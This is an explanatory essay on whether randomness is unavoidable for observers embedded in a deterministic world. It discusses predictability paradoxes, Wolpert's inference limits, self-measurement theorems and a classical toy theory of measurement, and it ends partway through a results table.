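# Is Randomness Unavoidable for an Observer Inside the World?

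## Determinism, unpredictability and randomness

A world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If such a world started twice in the same state, it would have the same history both times. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea its classic expression by imagining an intelligence that knows every force and every position at one instant and is therefore certain of the whole past and future. People living in Laplace's world could still lose at roulette and fail to forecast rain. On the usual view of chance, nothing there would happen by chance, but much of it would look random to them. This matters because two of the main interpretations of quantum mechanics, David Bohm's and Hugh Everett's, describe a deterministic world in which experiments still give random-looking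 results.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism and predictability have no logical connection when the predictor is a finite being inside the world. Mathematicians have given good reasons to think that no intelligence that is part of a world like ours could have enough computing power to predict that world's future. An indeterministic world could also be predictable for most purposes. If a particle popped into existence without cause once every thousand years, determinism would be false, but almanacs would still be accurate. Laplace's intelligence is outside the world it surveys, whereas an *embedded observer* is a physical part of the world he or she observes and predicts, as every actual person is. What such an observer can work out is a separate question from what the laws determine.

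The cosmologist Max Tegmark (1997) named the two standpoints in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. The *outside view* is the world as a complete description gives it, and the *inside view* is the world as an observer within it experiences it. Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, compared them to the perspectives of a bird and a frog. Where the frog sees two particles orbit each other, the bird sees all of time at once, so the particles' paths look like two strands of spaghetti wound together like a double helix. The frog itself is a thicker bundle of such strands. The two views of the same world need not look alike, and an observer inside the world can be surprised by events that the outside view fully specifies.

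Probability has two meanings here. *Chance* is probability that belongs to a process in the world, regardless of what anyone knows. A radium atom has some chance of decaying this year even if nobody has heard of radium. *Credence* is a person's degree of belief, between 0 and 1. The two are connected by the Principal Principle, which the philosopher David Lewis named in 1980. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should have a credence equal to that chance.

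Most philosophers have held that in a deterministic world every chance is 0 or 1, since anyone who knew the past and the laws would know every outcome. Barry Loewer and Carl Hoefer, among others, disagree. They hold that laws and chances are both part of the best summary of everything that happens, and that the best summary of a billion coin tosses may well include "heads has a chance of one half" even if Newton's laws determine each toss. This disagreement matters little for the present puzzle, because both sides accept that the full state of the world determines the toss and that the gambler does not know that state.

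Nor does the failure of determinism automatically bring chance with it. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* is John Norton's dome, a surface so shaped that a ball at its tip can, consistently with Newton's laws, rest there for ever or start to slide at any moment. The laws leave the outcome open and supply no odds. (Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system.)

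### Random processes and random products

The word "random" also has several meanings. Landsman (2019), in *Randomness?*, a review of randomness in quantum mechanics, pointed out that its opposite may be determinism, computability or compressibility, depending on how the word is used. For an observer, the most useful distinction is between process and product. A process is random if its outcomes come about by chance. A product, meaning a sequence of outcomes, is random if it has no pattern, however it was produced.

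A random process can produce a perfectly orderly result. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, and the chance of this is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, the same as for any other particular sequence of twenty tosses. Twenty tosses are too few for a formal test of pattern, because a rule that generates so short a string takes up about as much space as the string itself. But random tosses can also produce a pattern in longer sequences. A thousand fair tosses have a tiny but positive chance of giving more than 700 heads, and a suitable code can always shorten such a sequence.

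The digits of π are the reverse case, because geometry fixes every one of them, yet they behave like random numbers. *Can π generate itself?* (2026) used 314 trillion of these digits in place of random numbers. It turned them into coordinates of points in a unit square and counted the points within distance 1 of one corner. For random points, that share should be π/4, so four times the share is an estimate of π. The result was the most accurate estimate of this kind so far. As of August 2026, nobody had proved that π is *normal*, which would mean that every block of digits turns up as often as every other block of the same length.

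Even if π were proved normal, its digits would not be patternless in the strict sense, because a short computer program can print them to any length. A *patternless record* is a sequence of observations that no much shorter description can reproduce. Mathematicians make this precise by counting an infinite sequence as random if, for every n, the shortest program that prints its first n binary digits is at least about n digits long. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that, with programs written in a suitable code, the sequences that meet this definition are exactly those that pass every statistical test a computer could carry out. This is some evidence that the definition captures what people mean by disorder. Rival definitions exist, but they agree about almost every sequence.

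Almost all sequences are patternless. There are 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten digits.

Can a deterministic world produce a record that is patternless in this demanding sense? It can, and the standard example is a piece of mathematical pastry called the baker's transformation. Take a square, stretch it to twice its width and half its height, cut off the right half and stack it on the left. Then do it again. Follow one point, with horizontal coordinate p and vertical coordinate q, both in binary. Each round takes the first digit of p and moves it to the front of q:

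(0.p₁p₂p₃…, 0.q₁q₂q₃…) → (0.p₂p₃p₄…, 0.p₁q₁q₂…)

An observer who can tell only whether the point is in the left half or the right half sees the binary digits of the starting point, p₁, p₂, p₃, …, one after another. For almost every starting point that record is patternless, although a simple rule fixes each step. The disorder was already in the starting point's digits, which the rule reveals one at a time. If the point starts instead at p = 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, the observer sees left, right, left, right forever under the same rule.

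Whether a deterministic process looks random also depends on how closely the observer looks. If an idealised billiard table has a round obstacle on it, small differences in a ball's direction grow with each bounce off the obstacle. An observer who records which quarter of the table the ball is in every thirty seconds will get what looks like noise, while one who records its position to within two centimetres, ten times a second, will see a ball rolling around a table. The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded from theorems about such systems that no amount of observation could settle whether certain processes are deterministic. J. A. Winnie has disputed this, and the billiard table suggests why. The theorems concern observations at a given coarseness, and finer observations may reveal that the process is deterministic.

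A coin tossed under tightly controlled starting conditions lands the same way each time. People find ordinary tosses unpredictable because the result is sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, which they cannot know exactly. For this reason, Calude, Kroon and Poznanovic (2016), in *Free will is compatible with randomness*, count coin tossing as a weak form of randomness that does not require indeterminism.

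### What the two gods do not know

In all these cases the observer lacks some fact about the world, such as a digit of p or the spin of the coin. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) describes a different kind of ignorance. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

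Ordinary ignorance is uncertainty about which possible world is the actual one. Someone who does not know whether it is raining in Lima cannot rule out the worlds where it is or the worlds where it isn't, and a telephone call would rule out one kind. Lewis took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so learning a proposition narrows down which world could be actual. The gods already know which world is actual, so they have no propositions left to learn. But if one of them found out that he was the god on the tallest mountain, he would know more than before. Lewis concluded that this knowledge consists in correctly ascribing a property to oneself, here living on the tallest mountain, rather than in knowing a proposition.

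Philosophers call such beliefs self-locating. Someone with *self-locating uncertainty* does not know who, where or when they are, though they may know a full description of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this to having a perfect map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

Some philosophers distrust intuitions about omniscient gods, but more ordinary cases point to the same conclusion. John Perry, who was working on the problem at the same time as Lewis, described a professor who knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon. He gets up from his chair only when he realises that it starts *now*, although no fact on the timetable has changed.

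A more serious objection is that this is an old puzzle. Gottlob Frege observed that a person who doesn't know that the evening star and the morning star are the same planet can believe something of one and not of the other, and an increasingly influential view treats the gods as another instance of this. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that the stargazer lacks only a piece of objective information, that the two are one planet, whereas the gods already have all the objective information and are still ignorant. That seems right, provided the gods really have no way to pick themselves out.

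In Perry's example, Rudolf Lingens is an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads his own biography without recognising himself. Lewis noted that Lingens could work out who and where he is by reading enough. If the books establish that exactly one person in the world is having the experience he is having now, and that this person is Lingens on the sixth floor, he has his answer. A complete description therefore leaves an observer lost only if at least two positions in the world fit everything the observer experiences. This practically never happens to human beings, though copying a person exactly would bring it about.

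In the 2007 paper, Tegmark argued that if the physical world is a mathematical structure, as he believes, then nothing in it happens at random, and probability can enter physics only through this kind of ignorance, when observers do not know which member of some collection they are.

### Three claims and a lamp

So when someone says that a deterministic world must look random from inside, the statement could be any of three:

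1. There are events that no observer inside the world can predict.
2. An observer's record will be patternless.
3. Even a complete description of the world leaves an observer unsure what he or she will see.

None of these entails either of the others, and three small worlds are enough to prove it.

In one, a lamp glows green for years and then turns red for good. A mechanism in a sealed box fixes the day, and the laws let no trace of it out until the lamp changes. The woman who watches the lamp keeps a careful calendar but cannot predict the day, even though her record is very simple, a long run of green and then red. She would know the date if she had a complete description, so she is not ignorant in the way the gods are either. A less artificial example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a system that depends on details too fine for its observers to detect, but not infinitely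 fine. A short, exact specification would generate the system's whole history, but its observers could never obtain it.

In the next world, a lamp flashes once for each digit in the large table of random digits that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 1955. The flash is red if the digit is odd and green if it is even. The observer has a copy of the table, so she predicts every flash, although her record is patternless.

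The owner of the table can predict a patternless sequence because she has the record in advance. One argument against this case is that whoever can predict a process can win bets on it, and nobody can win systematically against a patternless sequence, so a predictable process should not be able to yield one. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, even proposed that randomness is a kind of unpredictability. But the betting argument shows only that a gambler cannot win systematically using a rule shorter than the record, and the owner uses the record itself.

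In the last of the three worlds, two people with total amnesia wake in rooms that look exactly alike, and their experiences are identical until noon. Each has a complete description of the world. At noon, a lamp in the north room will turn red and one in the south room will turn green, and both will stay that way. Both people can predict every event in the building, but neither knows which colour they will see. After noon, each person's record contains only one colour, repeated.

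The earlier difficulties disappear in a simple deterministic world with a single observer who is never copied. The light in front of her is on at the start, the laws keep it on, and she never sees anything else. Her record is "on", repeated, and its shortest description hardly grows over the years. She easily predicts the next entry. If she loses count of the days, she has a little self-locating uncertainty, since she cannot tell the third morning from the three-thousandth, but this makes no difference to what she will see. There may be things she cannot predict, such as the path of each atom in her own head, but they never show up in anything she observes.

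Her world is fully deterministic and she is fully embedded in it, yet what she sees is not random in any sense. Any argument that observers in a deterministic world must see randomness therefore has to include a premise that is false of her world, perhaps about how the world started or how many people in it share one point of view.

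## Can an observer inside a deterministic world predict it?

The woman with the lamp predicts everything she sees, but her world has almost nothing in it. Laplace's intelligence could predict everything in a richer deterministic world, but from outside. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) call this *external predictability*, and it follows from determinism. *Embedded predictability* would mean that some part of the universe, such as a person or a computer, could predict all the universe's future events. Rummens and Cuypers argue that determinism does not make this possible, no matter how brilliant the person or how large the computer.

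Karl Popper drew much the same distinction in 1950 and offered several arguments that a machine cannot predict its own future. One relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent mathematical system rich enough to include arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper thought a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to settle the consistency of the information it then held. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that prints an error message in response to any mathematical question, and its response would be easy to predict. Popper's other arguments concern what a finite machine can store and describe. Real observers face such limits, and limits on measurement too, but Rummens and Cuypers wanted to know whether anything would still prevent prediction without them. So they gave their predictor infinitely precise data and unlimited computing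 power.

### A prediction that defeats itself

In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Scriven and others pointed out that even a predictor like this would fail at one apparently easy task. Rummens and Cuypers reconstruct it in steps, which come to this:

1. At noon, the predictor writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. Call this digit P.
2. At one o'clock, a device will print 0 or 1. Call that digit A. The prediction is correct if P = A.
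3. Before one o'clock, somebody feeds the slip into the device.
4. The device prints whichever digit is not on the slip, so A = not-P.

Steps 2 and 4 together require that

P = not-P

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation. If the predictor writes 0, the device prints 1, and if she writes 1, it prints 0. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2023) gives a version of the paradox that is a computer program of a few lines. The user types in a prediction of whether the program will choose "true" or "false", and the program prints the other one. Since such a simple program has the same effect, the cause can't be anything special about people, although Scriven took the paradox to reveal an essential unpredictability in human behaviour.

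The predictor already knows every detail of the device's wiring, so knowing more would not help her. She can even know exactly what will happen. Suppose she habitually writes 0 when a calculation has no solution. She will then write 0 on the slip and the device will print 1, which she and everyone else can work out in advance. But she can't write the right digit, because a 1 on the slip would make the device print 0. The paradox therefore limits what she can announce more than what she can know. The device could keep her from even holding a true belief about it only if it were connected to her brain and responded to the belief itself.

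Calculating faster would not help the predictor either, though several philosophers, including David Lewis, thought the faster side would win. They imagined the predictor secretly working out how the device would respond to her prediction, the device's calculations allowing for this, the predictor allowing for that, and so on. But the device does not need to calculate anything. She commits to her prediction at noon, and the device then has an hour to read one digit and print the other. If the rules let her delay the prediction until the device had no time left to react, she could get it right, but that would hardly be a prediction.

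None of this makes the outcome indeterminate. If U₀ is the state of the universe at the start, the laws fix both digits:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

where g and h are whatever functions the laws supply. An observer outside the universe adds a prediction of her own, P*, and sets it equal to A. She has three equations and three unknowns, so she always succeeds. The predictor inside has no P*. Her prediction is P itself, one of the events that the laws have already fixed, and the demand that P = A is a third equation on only two unknowns. It may hold or it may not, depending on the laws and on how the universe started.

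In practice it often holds, or nearly. An astronomer's calculations are physical events, so in principle they exert a pull on Jupiter, but they barely change its orbit. Predictions may fail when the thing predicted responds strongly to them, though some succeed even then. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a device that always prints the digit on the slip, so that every prediction comes true. They regard this as an exception and think that feedback will generally leave the equation without a solution. That seems too pessimistic when the outcome can vary continuously. Suppose a pollster announces a candidate's share of the vote, and the announcement changes some votes. If the true share varies continuously with the announced share, at least one announcement will be exactly right. An announcement of 0 per cent can't be too high and an announcement of 100 per cent can't be too low, so the announced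 and true shares must coincide somewhere in that range.

The paradox also doesn't make the device's output disorderly. If the predictor writes 0 every day for a year, she will be wrong 365 times, but the device will produce 365 ones in a row. A friend who keeps his predictions to himself can be right every day. Rummens and Cuypers describe the output as unpredictable for every possible predictor, but it is unpredictable only for a predictor who has to hand over her prediction.

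### Is there anything to explain?

The device seems to show that even a well-informed insider could not know the whole future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that this is compatible with determinism, because no insider could ever have the information that Laplace's intelligence starts with. Even if an observer in a Newtonian universe listed every event in the history of the world so far, the list would not settle what happens a moment from now. Newton's laws also allow a world that contains everything on the list plus one more heavy body, whose pull makes things go differently. The future follows only from the list together with the statement that nothing else exists, and she could never get that statement by collecting local facts.

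The gap is easier to picture in special relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the only events that can affect an observer are those in her *past light cone*, the region from which light or something slower could have reached her. Suppose that at noon she predicts what will happen in the same place at 12:01. A flash given off three light-minutes away at 11:58 will arrive at 12:01, in time to affect the event, but at noon it is still one light-minute away and she has no trace of it. She might have foreseen the flash from the earlier state of its source, but something from farther away could have changed the source in the meantime. A later event's past light cone always includes regions outside the past light cone of the prediction. So nothing in the observer's past fixes any event at a finite distance in her future, even though the state of the whole universe does. This is an *epistemic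 horizon*, a limit that the laws or the observer's own make-up set on what she can learn.

Ismael concludes that people confuse different doctrines that are all called determinism. In classical electromagnetism, the state of the whole universe across a complete slice of spacetime fixes its future. But the events that are earlier from the point of view of somebody in the world do not necessitate each later one. Ismael also holds that at noon the flash has not already happened in any objective sense, because relativity puts no time order on events too far apart for light to connect. This further claim depends on what "already" ought to mean, and someone who doubts it can still accept that the observer lacks the information.

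This severely limits certainty, but it limits ordinary prediction much less. The philosopher Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that by this standard nobody could know that the universe contains no gold cube heavier than 100,000 tonnes. Dorst's main objection is that the observer doesn't need certainty. She can't prove that her list is complete, but she could guess correctly that it is. If she then used the list to calculate what the device would print, and handed over the slip, she would still be wrong, and Ismael's argument does not explain why.

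Our inability to learn the total may also be an accident of our physics. Dorst imagines a world like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules switch each cell on or off depending on its neighbors. If the grid had edges, with signs marking them as the end of the universe, an inhabitant could perhaps explore all of it and work out its complete state at some past moment.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that resolving the paradox does not require denying that a perfect predictor is possible, so Ismael's answer is unnecessary. In their example, somebody tells you that she correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that because you have heard this you will choose not to have them. Her statement is incoherent, though it involves neither determinism nor a perfect predictor. They add that the paradox would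 be the same with a being who does no calculation and simply receives information from the future.

Syrakos makes a similar point with a row of dominoes. The player has to indicate whether the last domino will fall by putting a block into one of two slots, but putting it in the slot for "it will fall" props the domino up. Described without the word "predict", the task is to make the domino either fall while the block is propping it up or stay standing with nothing to hold it, which is unsurprisingly impossible.

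Dorst imagines a scientist, Avi, who guesses the laws of nature and the state of the universe at some past time. Her envious colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a contrary device and then feed the result into the device. If he does, Avi's guess is wrong, and it will still be wrong however often she revises it, even though the state it describes is already past. Dorst finds this baffling if the laws are already there to be guessed. Dorst accepts that Avi's guess cannot logically be right if Trey carries out his plan, and that an explanation may not exist, but would prefer to have one, much as mathematicians prefer a proof that explains a theorem to one that only establishes it.

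Dorst's solution is to treat the laws as a summary of everything that ever happens, the view that Loewer and Hoefer apply to chances, so what the device does helps determine the laws. Guessing them is then like trying to name a tune on a piano when the only way to answer is to strike a key, which adds a note to the tune. This solution requires that the future not yet exist when the device guesses, and Dorst admits that one version of this idea, on which only the present exists, looks incompatible with some of our best physics.

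That is a lot to accept for an explanation that Dorst thinks we could do without, and there is a simpler account of Avi's bad luck. In a deterministic world, the past state that she is guessing about also leads her to make the guess. By the laws, each possible past state leads to one guess, one calculation by Trey and one output from the device. The guess is wrong in every history where Trey carries out his plan and the device works. Nothing has to interfere with Avi for this to happen. Someone who tries to write down a sentence that she will never write fails just as reliably, without anything interfering with her.

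So the paradox does not seem to need the kind of explanation Dorst wants. Ismael's point about the total is still a limit on people in our universe, and it would hold even if nobody had ever built a contrary device.

### Questions about one's own answers

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved that there is another limit which does not depend on contrary devices, and Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, put the mathematics more simply. Consider all the histories of the universe that the laws allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions, X and Y, each with a value in every history. X is the setup, which covers the question under consideration and any data or program that goes with it. Y is the final answer, either yes (+1) or no (−1), and each answer occurs in at least one history. The "device" may be a scientist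 with a computer, or with a telescope. It *infers* some feature of the world, Γ, if for each value γ that Γ can have there is a setup x such that

in every history with X = x, Y = +1 exactly when Γ = γ.

In other words, for every question of the form "does Γ have this value?", there is some way of setting up the device that guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert gives a tiny example with three histories, and here Γ can stand for the sky at noon:

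| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Sky at noon Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Under setup 1, the device correctly answers whether the sky will be clear, with yes in history a and no in history c. Under setup 2, it correctly answers whether the sky will be cloudy, because the only history with that setup is b, where the sky is clear and the device answers no. The device therefore infers the sky, even though the sky is always clear under setup 2. This generous definition can count a device as inferring something when it is right by accident. That makes Wolpert's negative results stronger, since a device that fails this easy test would also fail a harder one.

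Suppose we ask the device in the table whether its own answer will be no. It answers yes in history a and no in histories b and c, and all of these answers are false. Wolpert's *first demon theorem*, named after Laplace's intelligence, often called his demon, generalises this by showing that for every device there is some feature of the world that it does not infer.

To prove this, let Γ be Y, the device's own answer, and ask whether Y = −1. To answer correctly, the device needs a setup under which Y = +1 exactly when Y = −1. No such setup exists, because Y has a single value in each history.

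In Ismael's *The Open Universe*, a computer has to say whether the answer about to appear on its screen is "no". Ismael notes that this is an ordinary question about a physical fact, though it can look like a verbal trick. Any other computer could answer it truthfully, and so could the same computer at another time.

In a deterministic world, a computer may be unable to answer a question correctly even if the question does not mention the computer. In a case like one Wolpert describes, a computer will display yes or no at eleven o'clock. H is the set of noon states that the laws produce from all possible eleven o'clock states of the universe in which the display is yes. At ten o'clock, somebody asks the computer whether the state of the universe at noon will be outside H. The correct answer is yes only if the display at eleven is not yes. Giving the computer more time would not help, and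 neither would writing the correct answer into its program.

The theorem does not rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. It holds even in a universe with finitely many states, and would hold even if computers could do things that no ordinary computer can. Laplace could not avoid the theorem by building a second demon to answer the questions the first cannot, plus an overseer to pass each question to the right demon, because the whole team is one device. Wolpert's definition also covers instruments that observe the present and records of the past, so no instrument or archive can be infallible about everything.

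The theorem shows that for each observer there is some question whose answer she cannot infer. It does not show that any one question is beyond every observer, which would be needed to conclude that some events are unpredictable for everyone inside the world. Wolpert also proved that for any single feature of the world, some possible device can infer it. He remarks that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular questions rather than all of them.

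The *second demon theorem* is about two devices, Alice and Bob, that try to infer each other's answers. They are *distinguishable* if every setup of Alice can occur together with every setup of Bob. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other. If they could, Alice would have a setup that made her answer always the same as Bob's, and Bob would have one that made his answer always the opposite of Alice's. Since they are distinguishable, there would be a history with both setups, and in it their answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

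Wolpert illustrates this with a grid. Each square represents one history and contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. One device's setup is the choice of a row, and its answer is the purple spin in the square. The other's setup is the choice of a column, and its answer is the yellow spin. The purple device can infer the yellow one only if the two spins always agree in one row and always disagree in another. The yellow device can infer the purple one only if there are two such columns. Both conditions can't hold, because a row where the spins always agree would cross a column where they always disagree, and the spins in the shared square would have to both agree and disagree.

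It follows that at most one of several mutually distinguishable devices can infer all the others. A world might contain one person who could always work out what everyone else was going to answer, but not two, unless their setups were linked in some way.

### Can a part of the world simulate the whole?

A popular argument goes much further than Wolpert. Part of a system can't perfectly simulate the whole because it is smaller, so any model made inside the world must blur details or cover only a portion of the world. Whatever the model leaves out still affects what happens, and those effects look like random input inside the model. The conclusion is that every deterministic world looks random to its inhabitants. One writer who argues this way concedes that this is a little stronger than the argument supports.

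In a world of 1,000 switches, an observer made up of 100 of them has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, while the world has 2¹⁰⁰⁰. She can't have a different state for each possible state of the world, so many possible worlds must look the same to her.

However, she lives in only one of those worlds, and it may be easy to describe. If the other 900 switches are all off, or alternate between on and off, she could record this with a few of her own switches. The counting argument also fails in an infinite world, because an infinite part can be matched one for one with the whole, as the even numbers can with all the whole numbers.

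An observer's description of the world would have to include herself, but that is possible, since a computer program can print its own complete text. Prediction is harder. A computer that simulated the whole world step by step would have to simulate itself running the simulation, so it could never reach a future state before the world did. Syrakos also holds that no computer can perfectly predict its own future state, because the task is too complex. But an observer who can't predict each step of her own thinking may still be able to predict everything she looks at.

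Most predictions concern only part of the world. In relativity, what happens in a room over the next second depends only on what is now within about 300,000 kilometres of it, the distance light travels in a second. An observer therefore doesn't have to simulate the universe to predict what happens in the room, although relativity also prevents her from being certain of the future. She can usually ignore most of what is within that distance too. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that leave out nearly everything on Earth.

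The weakest step in the argument is the inference that whatever an observer's model leaves out will look random to her. Suppose someone models a room and leaves out the lighthouse across the bay. Every ten seconds, a flash appears on the wall that the model doesn't predict. After a minute or two, she can add a flash every ten seconds to the model, and it will then predict the flashes even if she never finds out about the lighthouse. Missing information shows up as noise only if the information is itself patternless or the system scrambles it on the way. The observer of the baker's transformation always lacks the digits still to come, yet her record is patternless from almost every starting point and perfectly regular from p = 1/3. Whether the world looks random to her depends on how it started as well as on her being only a part of it.

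The writer also infers that people may safely treat the missing information as real randomness, since no one inside a deterministic world could get hold of it. That will usually do no harm for the baker's transformation. But the modeller who treated the flashes on her wall as chance events would give up predictions she could easily have made.

Wolpert's theorem applies to the woman with the lamp, as long as the laws would allow her to answer either yes or no. Like every other predictor, she fails on some question. For example, she can't correctly answer whether her next answer will be "no", but she will still be right about the lamp every time.

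## What an observer inside the world can measure

Before an observer can predict anything, she has to find out how things are now, and there are limits on that too. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains him or her. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, and whether or not the system is deterministic. In outline, the argument is:

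1. An observer's record, such as a memory or a note, is part of the observer's physical state.
2. The observer is only part of the whole system, so there are at least two states of the whole in which the observer's own state is exactly the same.
3. The observer therefore has the same record in both.
4. So nothing in the record can show which of the two is the actual state.

The smallest example is a world of two switches, one of which is the observer. If the observer's switch is on, the other may be on or off, and nothing about the observer's switch shows which.

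The argument depends on step 2. For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains this step by pointing out that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole. That comparison fails in an infinite world, but the step needs only that the rest of the world could be different while the observer stayed the same. Even an observer with room for a full description of everything else could not tell from the description alone whether it was accurate. If the laws determine both the past and the future from the present state, she would also be unsure about both, because different present states must have different pasts and futures.

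*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) raises much the same point as an objection. It calls the theorem's requirement highly contentious, because there was never any reason to expect an apparatus to reveal the state of everything by its own state alone. This is a fair complaint about how much the theorem matters in practice. Anyone who reads a room's temperature from a column of mercury also assumes that the thermometer works. What an observer can learn by looking depends on what she can already take for granted. If the laws and starting conditions guarantee that the two switches always agree, then only two of the four states can occur, step 2 fails, and an observer who knows of the guarantee can read the state of the whole world from her own.

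The theorem also applies to entanglement, the quantum link that lets measurements on two separate systems agree more closely than separate facts about each could explain. Breuer showed that observers cannot measure such correlations between themselves and an outside system. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, he also concluded that an observer could not tell from inside whether a measurement had reduced the joint state of observer and object to a single result or left all the possible results in it.

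The physicist Carlo Rovelli has used the theorem to help explain why a measurement has a definite result for the observer who makes it. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* replies that a limit on what an observer can describe would not change how the system physically evolves. That seems right, and for the same reason the theorem does not make anything happen by chance.

### Observers made of particles

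An observer who can't learn the state of a system that includes her might still learn everything about a single particle in front of her. Finding out whether she can requires a theory that describes the observer and the particle in the same terms. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) proposed a simple one, called *nomic toy theory* for its emphasis on lawlike interactions. Everything in it, including observers, consists of classical particles that always have an exact position and momentum (mass times velocity), and its laws are deterministic. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) extended the theory to many more kinds of observer.

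Three things describe an observer's attempt to learn about an object:

- The *record-carrying variable* is the feature of the observer's physical state whose value is her record. If this is the position of a pointer, then the pointer's momentum makes no difference to what she has recorded. At the other extreme, her record could be her complete physical state.
- The *ready state* is the condition of the particles that she brings to the measurement. It may be that nothing about them is guaranteed in advance, or half their variables (every pointer is at zero, say, but could have any momentum), or everything.
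- A *measurement* is a physical interaction between those particles and the object, under the same laws as everything else, that correlates the record with the object.

The observer also knows which interaction took place and what the ready state guaranteed. Without this knowledge, she would have a number but not know what it measured. She starts with no knowledge of the object itself, because she would have needed an earlier measurement to get it.

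The laws limit which interactions are possible, and a little algebra lets us state the limit exactly. Any two quantities have a number called their *Poisson bracket*. A particle's position q and momentum p have the bracket {q, p} = 1, and reversing the order reverses the sign. Quantities that belong to different particles have bracket 0. Brackets of sums expand like products of sums. Two quantities are *compatible* if their bracket is 0. In the toy theory, as in ordinary mechanics without friction, interactions preserve brackets. This means that the final positions and momenta, written in terms of the initial ones, must have the same brackets as the initial ones.

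### Reading a position

Let the object have position q and momentum p, and let the observer's pointer have position Q and momentum P. To register the object's position, the pointer has to move from Q to Q + q. Suppose that an interaction did this and changed nothing else. The pointer's new position and the object's momentum would then have the bracket

{Q + q, p} = {q, p} = 1

But these quantities belong to different particles, so their bracket has to be 0. The laws rule this interaction out. The one they permit, which Fankhauser and colleagues work through, also gives the object a kick:

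q → q, p → p − P, Q → Q + q, P → P

Now the bracket comes out right:

{Q + q, p − P} = {q, p} − {Q, P} = 1 − 1 = 0

Suppose the pointer starts at 0 and the object has position 3 and momentum 5. If the pointer's momentum is 2, the pointer ends up at 3 and the object's momentum drops to 3. If the pointer's momentum is −7, the pointer still ends up at 3, but the object's momentum rises to 12. The observer sees the pointer at 3 in both cases, so she knows exactly where the object was and still is. She does not know what the object's momentum was, because it had no effect on the pointer, or what it is now, because she does not know how much the pointer changed it.

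She might try to measure the pointer's momentum beforehand, using a second pointer. But by the same rule, this would shift the first pointer's position by the second pointer's unknown momentum. The first pointer would no longer start at 0, so its reading would not give the object's position. She could measure the second pointer's momentum with a third, but the same problem would arise, and so on without end.

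She does better if she uses two pointers on the object, the first to register momentum and the second to register position. Suppose again that the object starts with position 3 and momentum 5, and that the pointers have momenta 1 and 2. The first pointer reads 5 and pushes the object to position 4. The second reads 4 and reduces the object's momentum to 3. The readings 5 and 4 are the exact momentum and position that the object had between the two measurements. But the observer can't tell where the object was at the start, and she doesn't know its momentum now. She learns the complete state for only one moment, after that moment has passed. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that something similar is true in quantum mechanics.

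They proved a general theorem about observers like this one, whose records are positions and whose pointers start at known positions with unknown momenta. Such an observer can learn a set of quantities about the object's initial state if and only if all of them are compatible with one another. One half of this is easy to see from the brackets. Suppose that two pointers end up displaying f + a and g + b, where f and g are quantities of the object, and a and b come from the pointers' own starting positions. The pointers' starting momenta can't appear in the readings, because they could have any value and would make the readings useless. The two displays are positions, so they are compatible, and the starting positions are compatible too. Therefore

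0 = {f + a, g + b} = {f, g} + {a, b} = {f, g}

and whatever she has learned must be compatible.

The observer can learn at most half as many independent quantities as there are variables. For one particle, she can learn the position, the momentum, or a mixture such as their sum, but only one of these. Two particles have four variables, so she can learn two quantities, which need not be individual positions or momenta. For example, the distance between the particles, q₁ − q₂, is compatible with their total momentum, p₁ + p₂, because the two brackets involved, 1 and −1, cancel. She could know both exactly without knowing the position or momentum of either particle.

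### Learning about the past, the future or both

An observer may want to know what the object was like before the measurement (*retrodiction*) or what it is like afterwards (*prediction*). Or she may want a *repeatable* measurement, one that would give the same result if somebody immediately did it again, so that what she learned about the object beforehand is still true of it. Gonda and colleagues worked out what she can learn in each case, for three kinds of record and three kinds of ready state. An observer whose record never varies learns nothing. The rest of their results are as follows:

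| Guaranteed about the ready state | Record | Retrodiction | Prediction | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Positions | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | Complete own state | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half | Positions | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Complete own state | Everything | Everything | Half |
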